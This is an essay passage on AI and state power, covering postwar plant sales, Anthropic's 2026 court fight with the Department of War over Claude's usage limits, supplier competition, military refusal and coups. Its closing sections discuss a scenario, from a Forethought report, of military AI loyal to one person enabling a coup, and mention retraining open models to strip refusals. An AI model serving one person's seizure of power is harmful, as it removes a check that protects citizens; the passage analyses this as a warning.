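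Ownership could be worth much more than labour. People own land, mineral rights and shares, and these could rise in value as an automated economy grew. But the state enforces property rights, and it could take a mine. Only the law or the difficulty of seizing the mine by force would stop it, so owners would depend on the courts that Aschenbrenner trusts. Patel's preferred answer was to spread AI widely during the takeoff, so that people outside the project would own valuable capital by the end of it.

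### What the government sold after 1945

Patel gave Boeing as an example of something society had that the government wanted. The government never owned Boeing, but it did own a large part of the factories that Boeing and other companies used during the war.

Private investors were reluctant to build arms plants that might be worthless in peacetime, so in 1940 the US government created the Defense Plant Corporation, which paid for more than 2,000 projects and usually leased the plants to companies. By the end of the war the government owned nearly all of the country's synthetic-rubber capacity, most of its capacity to make aircraft and magnesium, and more than half of its aluminium capacity. Boeing built B-29 bombers in government-financed plants at Renton and Wichita.

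The government had several reasons to sell its war plants. It didn't need most of them, because American factories had made about 96,000 aircraft in 1944 and the peacetime air force wanted a small fraction of that. Around ten million servicemen were coming home and needed jobs, and many people feared another depression. The government owed more than a year's national output, so it needed a growing economy to tax. It also had no managers or workforce of its own to run the plants.

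Congress also had a political aim. It passed the Surplus Property Act of 1944 partly to encourage private enterprise, help small businesses and discourage monopolies. Officials sold aluminium plants to Reynolds and Kaiser to create competitors for Alcoa, which had dominated the industry. The government often sold plants at a large loss. In 1946, U.S. Steel paid about $47.5 million for a Utah steelworks that had cost the government around $200 million.

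The government kept the plants it still needed. It held the synthetic-rubber plants until 1955, because natural rubber came mostly from Southeast Asia and a war could cut off the supply. It also kept some aircraft plants for companies to operate and sold others on condition that they could return to war production in an emergency. The bomb factories passed to the Atomic Energy Commission. Patel was right that the government wanted something from society, but it wanted working companies and taxpayers more than it wanted their capital.

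Automated factories would remove most of the reasons to sell. A plant that makes robots can switch from making weapons to building more plants, so peace would not leave it idle. It would not need an experienced company to run it, and the government would not need the taxes that a private buyer would pay. The government might still sell because Congress believed in private ownership, as it did in 1944, or because voters demanded it.

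Many of the wartime leases gave the company running a plant an option to buy it after the war. The government agreed to this when it urgently needed companies to make weapons, so the companies had a legal claim that outlasted the emergency. Few used their options, because plants were often cheaper to buy as surplus. The public could similarly insist on shares in an AI project while the government still needed taxpayers' money to build it. The shares would be worth something for as long as the courts could make the government honour them.

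## AI companies that refuse a government's terms

A government may struggle to replace a company that makes something it needs, though it can easily do without any one taxpayer. In 2026 Anthropic refused to let the American military use its Claude models without restrictions. The military lost a supplier it was relying on in a war, Anthropic lost its military contracts, and two courts disagreed about whether the government had broken the law.

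### Two exclusions

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic gave the military looser terms than it gave other customers, allowing foreign-intelligence analysis and offensive hacking, according to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (Northern District of California, 2026). In July 2025 the company won an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses".

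Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which AI chooses and attacks targets without a person deciding. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told officials that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare. He also said that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause in all its AI contracts.

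Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him three days to agree. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would declare it a supply chain risk, a label normally meant for suppliers with ties to foreign adversaries. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Lin later pointed out that these threats contradicted each other, because one treated the company as a danger to national security and the other as essential.

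Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, with up to six months for agencies that depended on them. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even if the work had nothing to do with defence. On 3 March he formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two different laws. The following morning Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei, sent him new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

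### Why the courts disagreed

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the two laws have different appeal routes. Lin, a trial judge in San Francisco, blocked the government's measures later that month and ruled for the company on 27 August. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled for the department by two votes to one on 25 September.

Lin had to interpret section 3252 of the military code, which covers the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a military system. She read it as a law against covert attacks, which would not include a supplier openly insisting on contract terms. The department's evidence was also thin, and its case rested on a four-page memo that Michael wrote one business day after Hegseth's announcement. Michael had warned that Anthropic might switch Claude off during an operation, but the department dropped this claim because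 Anthropic cannot reach a model once the military has installed it.

Lin also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it, and had denied the company a fair chance to respond beforehand. The government didn't try to defend Hegseth's ban on all business with Anthropic, and conceded that no statute allowed it.

In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit applied the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data "or otherwise manipulate" the product to disrupt its use. Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that Anthropic deliberately builds limits into Claude and that these had sometimes stopped it from doing what government users asked. The majority accepted that the company had "noble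 intentions" but said the definition depended "on what Anthropic does, not why", according to myMotherLode's *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*.

Anthropic had argued that "manipulate" should take its meaning from the hostile acts listed before it. Judge Karen Henderson agreed in her dissent. At the hearing in May, she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The majority settled the ambiguity in the government's favour because national security was at stake, according to the law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

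The majority's reading is hard to limit, since every software company decides what its product will and won't do. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) asks whether a logistics company would become a supply chain risk by refusing to send its staff into a war zone without enough protection. Anthropic argues in its request for a rehearing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

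The two laws are worded differently, but the courts also disagreed about the government's motive. Lin noted that the department had accepted the same two restrictions for two years and called them a risk only after the argument became public. The D.C. Circuit majority thought the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the department considered essential, not for the company's views on AI policy. The courts were also judging different acts. Lin considered the president's order and the ban on all business with Anthropic, while the D.C. Circuit considered only the company's exclusion from the department's own supply chain.

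For now, the department can refuse to use Claude and stop its contractors from using it in their work for the department, but it cannot order them to cut all ties with Anthropic. Steptoe says the department has not posted the formal exclusion order it needs to apply the ban widely.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*), and the court had not announced a decision by early December. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects a rehearing because the full court has, since 2018, reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive. But on 2 December the full court declined to revisit a ruling that let the administration expand fast-track deportations (Lotshaw, 2026,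 *DC Circ. Won't Rehear Expedited Removal Case*).

### Can an army depend on such a supplier?

The government's best argument is that an army can't rely on technology that a supplier might withdraw during a war. Patel sided with Anthropic but accepts this argument. In his 2026 essay, he imagines Elon Musk offering the military his Starlink satellite service while reserving the right to cancel if Musk decides that a war lacks Congress's approval. Patel writes that no defence secretary should agree to this condition, though it sounds reasonable, and that in Hegseth's place he would probably have turned down Anthropic's terms too.

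Some of the evidence supports the government. Michael said that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of their restrictions. An Anthropic executive also questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Media reports identified the operation as the January capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). Amodei later told the department that he had no objection to that use, but a commander could reasonably worry that Anthropic might object to the next one.

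Hegseth also argued that elected leaders, rather than technology executives, should decide how the military fights. Amodei agreed that military decisions belong to the government. He claimed only that a company may decide what its product is fit for and decline to sell it for anything else.

Anthropic had less power to interrupt a war than Musk had with Starlink. Musk could turn off the satellite service, but Anthropic couldn't turn off or alter the copies of Claude that the military had installed, or see what anyone typed into them. It could only withhold later models. That would still matter in a long war, especially if AI was improving quickly, but the department would have time to find another supplier, and Anthropic had offered to help it do so.

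All this is a good reason not to buy Claude, but it doesn't justify punishing Anthropic. When Lin first blocked the measures in March, she wrote that the department "could just stop using Claude", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*. The government replied that Claude could still reach the military inside other contractors' products. That is a real problem, although Lin thought ordinary procurement rules could deal with subcontractors.

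Joel Thayer, who filed a brief for the government, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), he objects to a supplier of mission-critical AI keeping control over lawful military uses. But if a company may decline all of the government's business, it is odd to call the company a security risk for declining some. The difference matters only once the military depends on the company, and the military can settle the terms before that happens.

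### What the refusal cost

Anthropic feared that the measures would cost it at least half of its defence-related revenue, and billions of dollars in 2026. More than a hundred business customers asked whether they could safely keep working with it. One partner switched to a competitor's model for a civilian contract with the Food and Drug Administration.

Anthropic survived comfortably. On 19 November it raised $81.3 billion in the largest stock market listing so far, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. That was about 400 times the most it could have earned from its 2025 agreement with the department. It could afford to refuse because most of its customers were outside the department. A company that made only weapons would have found refusal much harder, since its government is usually its main customer and controls sales to any others.

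The main burden of the dispute on the department was the time it took to stop using Claude. Hegseth had promised to do so by late August, but the department didn't say it had stopped until 5 October, according to MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*. A week earlier, people familiar with the matter said, the military was still using Claude in operations against Iran, which the United States and Israel had attacked the day after Hegseth's announcement. Claude was built into Maven, the military's main platform for organising intelligence, and was hard to remove. Lauren Kahn, a former defence official, said such systems are "not just plug and play".

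Michael was slightly less definite in November. When CNBC asked whether the Pentagon used Claude at all, he answered, "Not for sort of war activities", according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He also complained that Anthropic did not allow weapons development, but RedState, which is generally friendly to the administration, reports that the company did.

OpenAI announced a deal with the department within hours of Hegseth's announcement, and the department has also signed contracts with Google and xAI. Hegseth's January order required all such contracts to allow "any lawful use", so the companies presumably accepted that term. OpenAI said that its deal included safeguards, which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his staff. Some employees at Google and OpenAI filed a court brief supporting Anthropic.

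In the bargaining model, a supplier's leverage depends on how much worse the next best supplier is and how much it costs to switch. Suppose Claude is worth 100 a year to the department, a rival's model is worth 90, and switching has a one-time cost of 15. Switching would lose the department 25 in the first year, so it would concede at most 25 to keep Claude. If no rival existed, it would concede up to 100. The department conceded neither use, although it put up with seven months of disruption. The cost of switching now protects the companies that replaced Anthropic.

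Anthropic had more leverage when it had something others lacked. In April it announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding security flaws. The National Security Agency, which is part of the department, reportedly began using it that month, though the designation was still in force. In May Michael called Mythos "a separate national security moment". But its lead also attracted pressure, and in June the government used export controls to take the model off the market.

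### Patel's essay

Patel sees the dispute as an early version of a much larger one. He expects AI to make up 99% of the workforce within twenty years, including soldiers and police, so whoever decides what the AI will refuse to do will have enormous power. He doesn't want the government to make that decision. He joined a court brief supporting Anthropic, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

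Patel also thinks a president has many other ways to hurt a company that resists. The federal government influences permits for the power stations that data centres need, enforces antitrust law, and buys from the companies that supply Anthropic with chips and money. When he wrote the essay in March, prediction markets gave an 81% chance that the government would back down over the designation. In December one of the two designations was still in force.

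Aschenbrenner compared letting private companies build superintelligence to letting Uber improvise the atomic bomb. Patel replies that AI is more like industrialisation, which also produced terrible weapons. Free countries banned or regulated those weapons without letting the state take over every factory. Patel similarly wants to ban specific destructive uses of AI, such as cyberattacks, and to pass laws against government abuses such as mass surveillance.

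His other reply is that the government does not need to take over a company when it can buy from half a dozen competitors. Because that argument depends on the competitors existing, he concedes that a sole builder of robot armies should not be a private company. He disagrees with Aschenbrenner mainly because he expects many competitive companies at every stage of the supply chain.

### Competition makes refusal easier to get round

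Competition protects a government from a company that wants to dictate to it, but it also helps a government that wants to do something most companies would refuse. If seven companies can do the work, they can stop the government only if all seven refuse. If each independently has a 90% chance of refusing, the chance that all seven refuse is 0.9⁷, or about 48%. With three companies it would be 73%. If each has only a 50% chance of refusing, the chance that all seven refuse is less than 1%. In practice, the companies' decisions aren't independent because they watch one another, and the government's treatment of Anthropic has probably made the others less willing to refuse.

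Patel thinks open models, which anyone can download and run, will make refusal pointless within a year or two. In his surveillance example, he assumes that the United States has 100 million security cameras and that AI looks at one frame from each every ten seconds. If each frame takes 1,000 tokens (the units in which AI companies charge for text and images), each camera would need about 3.2 billion tokens a year. At ten cents per million tokens, that would cost about $315 per camera, or about $30 billion in total. He expects the price of tokens to fall tenfold each year, which would bring the total to about $300 million two years later.

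The calculation covers only the cost of analyzing the images. The government would also have to collect them, and many of the cameras belong to shops, landlords and homeowners. Patel points out that the government can often buy, without a warrant, data that people have shared with companies, so the cameras' owners might not be much of an obstacle. He is probably right about open models for this kind of work, since analyzing camera images doesn't require the best AI.

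Open models are less useful for a war against a rival with better models. Some of the strongest open models also come from China, and the American government has begun to restrict them. Howard and Lerman (2026) report in *DeepSeek Order Raises Stakes For AI Supply Chain Diligence* that it has used its supply chain powers against the Chinese company DeepSeek. Still, a government that downloads an open model can keep it permanently and retrain it to remove any refusals. That would solve the problem that worried Hegseth and leave the company that made the model with no leverage.

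In 2024 Patel hoped that spreading AI widely would protect people from the state. By 2026 he doubted that citizens could use it to check the government as effectively as the government could use it to watch them. Competition between AI makers may stop a company from becoming a dictator, but he no longer expects it to restrain a government that already has a monopoly on force.

### Will there be many competitors?

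So far, events have fit Patel's expectation fairly well. The department found at least three other suppliers of advanced AI and replaced Claude in seven months. Patel also expects almost anyone to be able to train a model as good as today's best within a year, a shorter delay than the two years Aschenbrenner expected for open models.

But if AI research went ten times faster during a takeoff, as Aschenbrenner expects, a company twelve months behind the leader would be behind by ten years of research at today's pace, and a company three months behind by two and a half years. Followers might speed up too, but only once their own AI could do the research. Competition could therefore look healthy until shortly before it collapsed.

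Patel's claim about every stage of the supply chain is weaker. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, sells the machines that print the most advanced chips, and very few companies can make those chips. Anthropic's $81.3 billion listing shows how much money the leading companies can raise, and few newcomers could match it. Robot armies would need factories as well as AI, so a country could have ten good AI companies but only one organization able to make armed robots in large numbers. If only the government could legally own those robots, every manufacturer would have the same customer.

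Patel concludes that even if he is right about competition, individual companies can't solve the problem by refusing. He estimates that a refusal by the leading companies would delay a determined government by about a year, which helps only if lawmakers use the time. He wants laws against AI surveillance and censorship, but not an AI regulator, because officials could stretch terms such as "threats to national security" to cover whatever they liked. The D.C. Circuit's broad reading of "manipulate" gives this concern some support. But officials could also weaken the laws he wants by stretching their wording. He recalls that the National Security Agency once justified collecting the phone records of nearly every American under a law that allowed it to gather only "relevant" ones.

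## Soldiers who refuse orders, and armed resistance

A company that refuses a government can delay it for a while, but soldiers who refuse can bring it down, because a government that cannot count on its own forces has no other way to make people obey. Aschenbrenner mentioned this check to Patel, saying the military works because generals must not follow unlawful orders. But he gave it no weight when they argued about whether Americans could resist their government by force.

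### Destroying a country and governing it

Patel thought that a government without superintelligence would struggle to seize total power, because people have AK-47s and AR-15s. Aschenbrenner said it could crush the AR-15s. Patel answered that this would be hard, which was why Vietnam and Afghanistan had been so difficult. Aschenbrenner said, "They could just nuke the whole country." Patel agreed, but said superintelligence would make the job easier.

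He conceded too much. A nuclear weapon can destroy a city, but it can't collect the city's taxes, search a cellar, or arrest one man and leave his neighbours alone. Policing takes people on the ground who are willing to do it. A reader of Zvi Mowshowitz's post on the interview similarly argued that a ruler who doesn't want extinction can't bomb the world into the shape he prefers, whereas superintelligence could let him impose it.

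Controlling a hostile population takes many soldiers. In *Force Requirements in Stability Operations* (1995), the RAND analyst James Quinlivan found that past campaigns had needed about 20 soldiers or police for every 1,000 residents. The American army's 2006 counterinsurgency manual gives the same figure as a minimum. At that ratio, a country of 340 million would need 6.8 million soldiers and police. The United States has fewer than three million, including reservists, and many of them would have relatives among the people they were policing. The ratio is only a rule of thumb, and Jeffrey Friedman, in *Manpower and Counterinsurgency* (2011), found no threshold above which governments reliably win. But the shortfall is large enough that the ratio doesn't need to be exact.

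Robots could fill the 6.8 million places if they could search a house, which none can do yet. That is about a third of the 20 million robots that Binder's automated economy has by about the fourth year.

Patel's examples are weaker evidence that armed citizens can resist a government than they seem. At the peak, the United States had more than 500,000 troops in Vietnam and South Vietnam had around a million, which put them well above Quinlivan's ratio, and they still lost. But the war ended with an invasion by North Vietnam's regular army, which had tanks and foreign suppliers. In both wars the Americans could also go home, whereas a government fighting its own people cannot withdraw and would probably accept much heavier losses.

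Armed resistance still makes governing harder. More than 58,000 American soldiers died in Vietnam and about 2,400 in Afghanistan, and voters tired of both wars partly for that reason. A government that lost robots instead would face much less public pressure to stop fighting. Cheap drones may help rebels too. In late 2023, armed groups in Myanmar used drones they built from commercial parts to overrun scores of army posts. The army then bought large numbers of drones and jammers from abroad and recovered some of the ground. When both sides have similar machines, the side with more factories has a large advantage.

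Governments that lose to armed rebels often lose because their own soldiers stop fighting. The Afghan and Syrian armies both collapsed this way while they still had weapons. The Afghan government had about 300,000 soldiers and police on paper in August 2021, but the Taliban took nearly every provincial capital in ten days, mostly from garrisons that surrendered or went home. Syria's army held on through 13 years of civil war and then dissolved in less than two weeks in late 2024.

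### How refusal spreads

Soldiers in a collapsing army try to guess what other soldiers will do. In *Seizing Power*, the political scientist Naunihal Singh found the same guessing in coups. He compiled data on 471 attempts between 1950 and 2000 and spent 300 hours interviewing participants. He argues that a coup is a coordination game, in which "each individual has an incentive to do what others are doing" (quoted in Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*). The side with more guns or more public support can lose if officers expect it to lose.

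Most of the officers Singh interviewed in Ghana said that their politics had little to do with the side they chose in a coup, according to *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach 2017). They wanted to be on the winning side, and they felt responsible for their men. This would explain why coups are rarely bloody. *#Reviewing Seizing Power* in The Strategy Bridge notes that officers do not want to waste their soldiers' lives on a lost cause or fire on their own army. The wish to be on the winning side would also explain why plotters try to seize the radio station, where they can announce that they have already won. Singh calls this "making a fact", according to Australian Outlook.

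The Soviet coup of August 1991 shows how much leaders' expectations about whether soldiers will obey can matter. The plotters had the top commanders on their side and far more force than Boris Yeltsin, who was defending the parliament building. Yeltsin's supporters spread the word that troops were deserting the plotters in large numbers. The plotters became almost certain that their soldiers would not obey and called off the attack at the last moment.

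A government would not have to automate its whole army to stop a mutiny from spreading. Suppose an army has 100 units. The boldest will refuse an order even if nobody else does, the next will refuse once one other unit has, the next once two have, and so on up to the most cautious, which waits for the other 99. Each refusal sets off the next until the whole army refuses. Now replace the unit that was waiting for five refusals with robots that always obey. Five units still refuse, but the next human unit is waiting for six, so the refusals stop there. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) applies the same arithmetic to riots. Real units are not spaced so neatly, and many might refuse at about the same point, so replacing one unit would rarely be enough to stop the refusals.

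Orbach thinks Singh makes too little of belief and loyalty. In July 1944, the German officers who tried to kill Hitler kept telling their colleagues that the whole army had joined them, but nobody could believe it once Hitler turned out to be alive, because everyone knew that the soldiers admired him. In Japan in 1936, rebel officers held central Tokyo and some generals sympathised, until the emperor ordered the army to put the rebellion down. Turkish plotters seized a television station in 2016 but still failed, after President Erdoğan spoke to the nation through an aide's phone and crowds surrounded the tanks.

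These cases amend Singh's theory more than they refute it, since loyalties also shape what soldiers expect of one another. A constitution can shape those expectations too. If every officer expects the others to follow the law, joining a coup looks like joining the losing side. Aschenbrenner could fairly cite this as evidence that institutions matter. But a constitution has this effect through what soldiers believe about each other, and the obedience of robots controlled by one person wouldn't depend on such beliefs.

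### Leipzig, Berlin and Beijing

In June 1989 the East German parliament endorsed China's use of the army against protesters in Beijing, and many East Germans took this as a warning. On 9 October about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig. The authorities had assembled some 8,000 police, soldiers and militia, and hospitals had prepared for casualties. Some militia members had refused to turn up. The acting party chief in Leipzig could not get clear instructions from Berlin, and when he saw the size of the crowd, he pulled his forces back. Nine days later the country's leader, Erich Honecker, resigned.

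A month after the march, a party spokesman mistakenly announced that East Germans could travel to the West immediately. Crowds gathered at the Berlin crossings. At Bornholmer Strasse, the officer in charge, Harald Jäger, repeatedly phoned his superiors but got no usable order. He had armed men with him, but people in the crowd might have been crushed against the gate, and he opened it at about 11:30 p.m.

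Nobody ordered either man to shoot. Leaders in Berlin were unsure what their forces would do, and more than 300,000 Soviet soldiers in the country were staying in barracks on Mikhail Gorbachev's instructions. So the check worked before anybody had to refuse. East Germany had gone to great lengths to prevent refusal at the same border. At least 140 people died at the Berlin Wall or in connection with it between 1961 and 1989, many of them shot by guards. Commanders sent the guards out in changing pairs, so that neither guard knew whether he could trust the other. The government was using Singh's coordination problem to its advantage, though it took two guards to do the work of one.

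On 18 May 1989 Major General Xu Qinxian, who commanded the 38th Group Army, received an oral order to bring his troops into Beijing to enforce martial law. He passed it on but refused to lead them himself. His superiors replaced him, and a court later sentenced him to five years in prison. Two days after he refused, other units set out for the centre of the city, and residents stopped them by standing in the road. The soldiers withdrew to the outskirts, where their officers gave them two weeks of political instruction. On the night of 3 June the troops came back with live ammunition, and the 38th Group Army was among them. Estimates of the dead range from a few hundred to several thousand.

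Because Xu refused, China's leaders lost a general and perhaps a little time. They could choose from many armies, their high command was united after their rivals in the party had lost, and they could easily replace anyone who wavered. But they still needed tens of thousands of other men to obey, and in May they could not be sure those men would. If the first column had been robots, the crowd in the road would have had no soldiers to talk to.

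### The soldiers who wanted to go home

Refusal can also limit what a democracy does abroad. In January 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and it wanted large garrisons in Europe and Asia. The War Department announced that it would cut monthly discharges from about 800,000 to 300,000. Thousands of soldiers marched in Manila, and protests followed in Guam, Honolulu, Frankfurt, Paris and elsewhere. On Guam the men burned an effigy of the Secretary of War.

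Many of the protesting soldiers were, strictly speaking, close to mutiny, but the army punished few of them. General Eisenhower, then chief of staff, banned further demonstrations and published a firm timetable for sending men home. The army shrank from about eight million soldiers when Germany surrendered to fewer than two million by the middle of 1946. The protesters were only partly responsible, because the army was already shrinking quickly and families were flooding Congress with letters. But the government gave way to both the protesters and the families, and President Truman later complained that the forces had disintegrated.

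The clearest evidence that a government with the most powerful weapons can still depend on its people is that the atomic bomb did not help Truman garrison Korea or the Philippines. He needed soldiers willing to stay, and because they and their parents could vote, he eventually had to make do with fewer of them. With a robot garrison, he would not have faced soldiers asking to go home.

### Counting campaigns and defections

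Individual cases prove little about how often refusal decides the outcome. *Why Civil Resistance Works*, a 2008 article by Stephan and Chenoweth that they later expanded into a book, is the best-known attempt to count. They listed 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006, most of which sought to change a regime, end an occupation or secede, and classified each as mainly violent or mainly nonviolent. They counted a campaign as successful if it achieved its stated goal within two years of ending and had a visible effect on the outcome. By this measure, 53% of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, against 26% of the violent ones.

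Stephan and Chenoweth also recorded whether the security forces had defected, counting only large-scale failures to carry out orders. Defections occurred in 52% of successful nonviolent campaigns and 32% of successful violent ones. They report that defections made success 46 times more likely among the 94 nonviolent campaigns with enough data.

The 46.5 figure is an odds ratio, so it multiplies the odds of success rather than the probability. Suppose that without defections a campaign is half as likely to succeed as to fail. Multiplying those odds by 46.5 makes it about 23 times as likely to succeed as to fail. Leaving partial successes aside, its chance of success nearly triples, from 33% to 96%. The estimate is also shaky because it comes from a model with nine variables and only 94 campaigns. The later book puts the gain in the probability of success at 60%, according to E-International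 Relations' review, *Why Civil Resistance Works*.

Reverse causation is a bigger problem. The data include defections up to the end of the campaign, and if Singh is right that soldiers abandon a government when they expect it to lose, some defections will be a result of the campaign's success, not a cause of it. Stephan and Chenoweth acknowledge that their design can't establish causality. They also expected to find that nonviolent methods made defection significantly more likely, but did not. They suggest that officials sometimes change sides when soldiers don't, as in many of the European revolutions of 1989.

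Later critics have mostly attacked the comparison between peaceful and violent campaigns. Dworschak (2023), in *Civil resistance in the streetlight*, reran the book's eight main models and found that the advantage of nonviolence was not statistically significant in three of them. He also suspected that the list omitted failed peaceful campaigns, because a protest that fizzles out seldom makes the news abroad, while a failed rebellion with many dead does. When he added simulated failures to one of the models with a significant result, a single failure was usually enough to make the result insignificant. Anisin (2020), in *Debunking the Myths Behind Nonviolent Civil Resistance*, extended the data back to 1800, added cases he thought were missing, and found that 48% of nonviolent campaigns succeeded. Crabtree and Holbein (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?*, go further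 and say that the book misreported some results in its own favour.

Dworschak says that none of this shows that peaceful resistance fails, and so do Crabtree and Holbein. Dworschak's tests also do not address the separate finding about defection, though that finding rests on the same list of campaigns. Theory, interviews and the histories of several collapses support the defection finding too, so the case for it is stronger than the regression alone suggests. But about half of the successful peaceful campaigns won without any large defection by the security forces, so soldiers are one check among several. Chenoweth (2020), in *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance*, found that civil resistance had become less effective during the 2010s and attributed this partly to states getting better at responding to it.

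### The duty to refuse

Most refusals in these cases came from conscience, fear or homesickness. American law requires soldiers to refuse an order only if it is illegal and they know it, or a person of "ordinary sense and understanding" would know it. A soldier who carries out such an order has no defence. Soldiers must obey lawful orders, and under the military's trial manual they presume that an order is lawful unless it is patently illegal, such as an order to commit a crime.

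Military courts applied this test to Lieutenant William Calley, whose men killed several hundred Vietnamese villagers at My Lai in 1968. Some of the soldiers refused to shoot, but enough obeyed for the massacre to go ahead. Calley received a life sentence and served about three and a half years, mostly confined to his own quarters. German courts took a similar view of guards who had shot people at the Berlin Wall, although many received suspended sentences.

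In the short run, refusing an order is riskier for a soldier than obeying it. If a court later finds that the order was lawful, he has committed a crime, which can carry the death penalty in wartime. In 1995 an army medic, Michael New, refused to wear United Nations insignia on a mission to Macedonia because he thought the order was unconstitutional. A court-martial convicted him and gave him a bad-conduct discharge. The duty to refuse unlawful orders is therefore a much better safeguard against a massacre than against a deployment of doubtful legality, and a government misusing its army is more likely to begin with such a deployment.

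The duty has come under strain in the United States since 2025. In February of that year Hegseth removed the top uniformed lawyers of the army and the air force, saying he did not want them to be roadblocks to the president's orders. In June Trump sent National Guard troops and marines to Los Angeles over the governor's objection, and the troops obeyed. In September a federal judge ruled that the government had broken the law that limits the use of soldiers as police. The government appealed.

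That month the military also began to destroy boats it said were carrying drugs, and it had killed more than 100 people by the end of the year. The administration says the country is in an armed conflict with the cartels. Many specialists in the law of war disagree, and if they are right, the killings were murder. In the first attack, a second strike killed two survivors. The Pentagon's law of war manual uses firing on the shipwrecked as its example of a clearly illegal order, though officials maintained the strike was lawful. By the end of 2025, nobody was publicly known to have refused orders to carry out the strikes. The admiral in charge of the region announced in October that he would retire early, reportedly after disagreements about them.

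In November 2025 six Democratic members of Congress, all of whom had served in the military or the intelligence agencies, released a video reminding troops that they can refuse illegal orders. They did not say which orders they meant. Trump called this seditious behaviour, "punishable by DEATH". Hegseth censured one of the six, Senator Mark Kelly, a retired navy captain, and moved to reduce his rank and pension. In February 2026 a grand jury in Washington declined to indict the lawmakers, and two days later a federal judge blocked Hegseth's action against Kelly.

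The law on refusing unlawful orders has not changed, and civilians may still talk about it. But a soldier who doubts an order now has fewer independent lawyers to ask, and a commander-in-chief who treats reminding soldiers of that law as a crime. Little in the record since 2025 suggests that American troops would refuse an order whose legality is merely disputed. We can't infer from it what they would do if a president told them to fire on a crowd or close Congress.

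### An army loyal to one person

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that AI could entirely remove the check that soldiers provide by refusing orders. Even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers, but an AI workforce could be loyal to one person or a small group. That person or group could then attempt a coup, including from inside the government, without persuading anyone else to join.

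Military AI could end up obeying a head of state over the law without anyone planning it. Forethought expects public pressure for military AI to follow the law, and expects armies to be cautious. But heads of state often command the armed forces, so they have a respectable reason to ask that the machines obey them. A system might be told to follow both the law and the president, with no clear rule for when they conflict. A war or the threat of one could push governments to deploy it before anyone had settled which takes priority.

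Forethought adds that today's military AI simply follows instructions, and its human operators are responsible for keeping within the law. If the operators are removed and nothing replaces their judgment, that legal check disappears, even though the law hasn't changed. In 2026 the Pentagon insisted on "any lawful use" of the AI it buys, which leaves the department to decide what is lawful. A machine that accepts the department's decision cannot refuse an order as some of Calley's soldiers did.

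Partly automating the army might be enough for a coup. Coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening, and obedient machines could stop a refusal from spreading, as in the example of the hundred units. Once in power, the new ruler could replace strikers with AI workers, and eventually replace his own supporters too. Generals and ministers have usually helped rulers in return for a share of power, but a ruler who will soon be able to do without them can't credibly promise one. Some may therefore refuse to help while the ruler still needs them.

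Forethought wrote this as a warning, and the scenario depends on AI much more capable than today's. Forethought's proposed remedies include dividing control of military AI and training it to refuse illegal orders, as human soldiers sometimes do.

### What refusal adds to the cost of coercion

In the bargaining model from the beginning, C is what a government loses by forcing people to comply. The evidence on defection suggests splitting it in two:

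C = F + r × L

F is the direct cost of using force, r is the chance that the forces refuse or change sides, and L is what the ruler loses if they do, which may be his office or his life. Suppose F is 10, L is 200 and the ruler thinks there is a 20% chance that soldiers would refuse to fire on a peaceful crowd. Then C = 10 + 0.2 × 200 = 50, the figure in the original example, and 40 of that comes from the risk of refusal. If robots cut that risk to 1%, C and the most that people can demand both fall to 12.

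The chance of refusal depends on the order. Soldiers will almost always obey an order to guard a building or deliver supplies. If r is already 1% for orders like these, C is 12 with human soldiers too, and robots make no difference. Robots therefore make coercion easier most of all for the worst orders, because people are most likely to refuse those.

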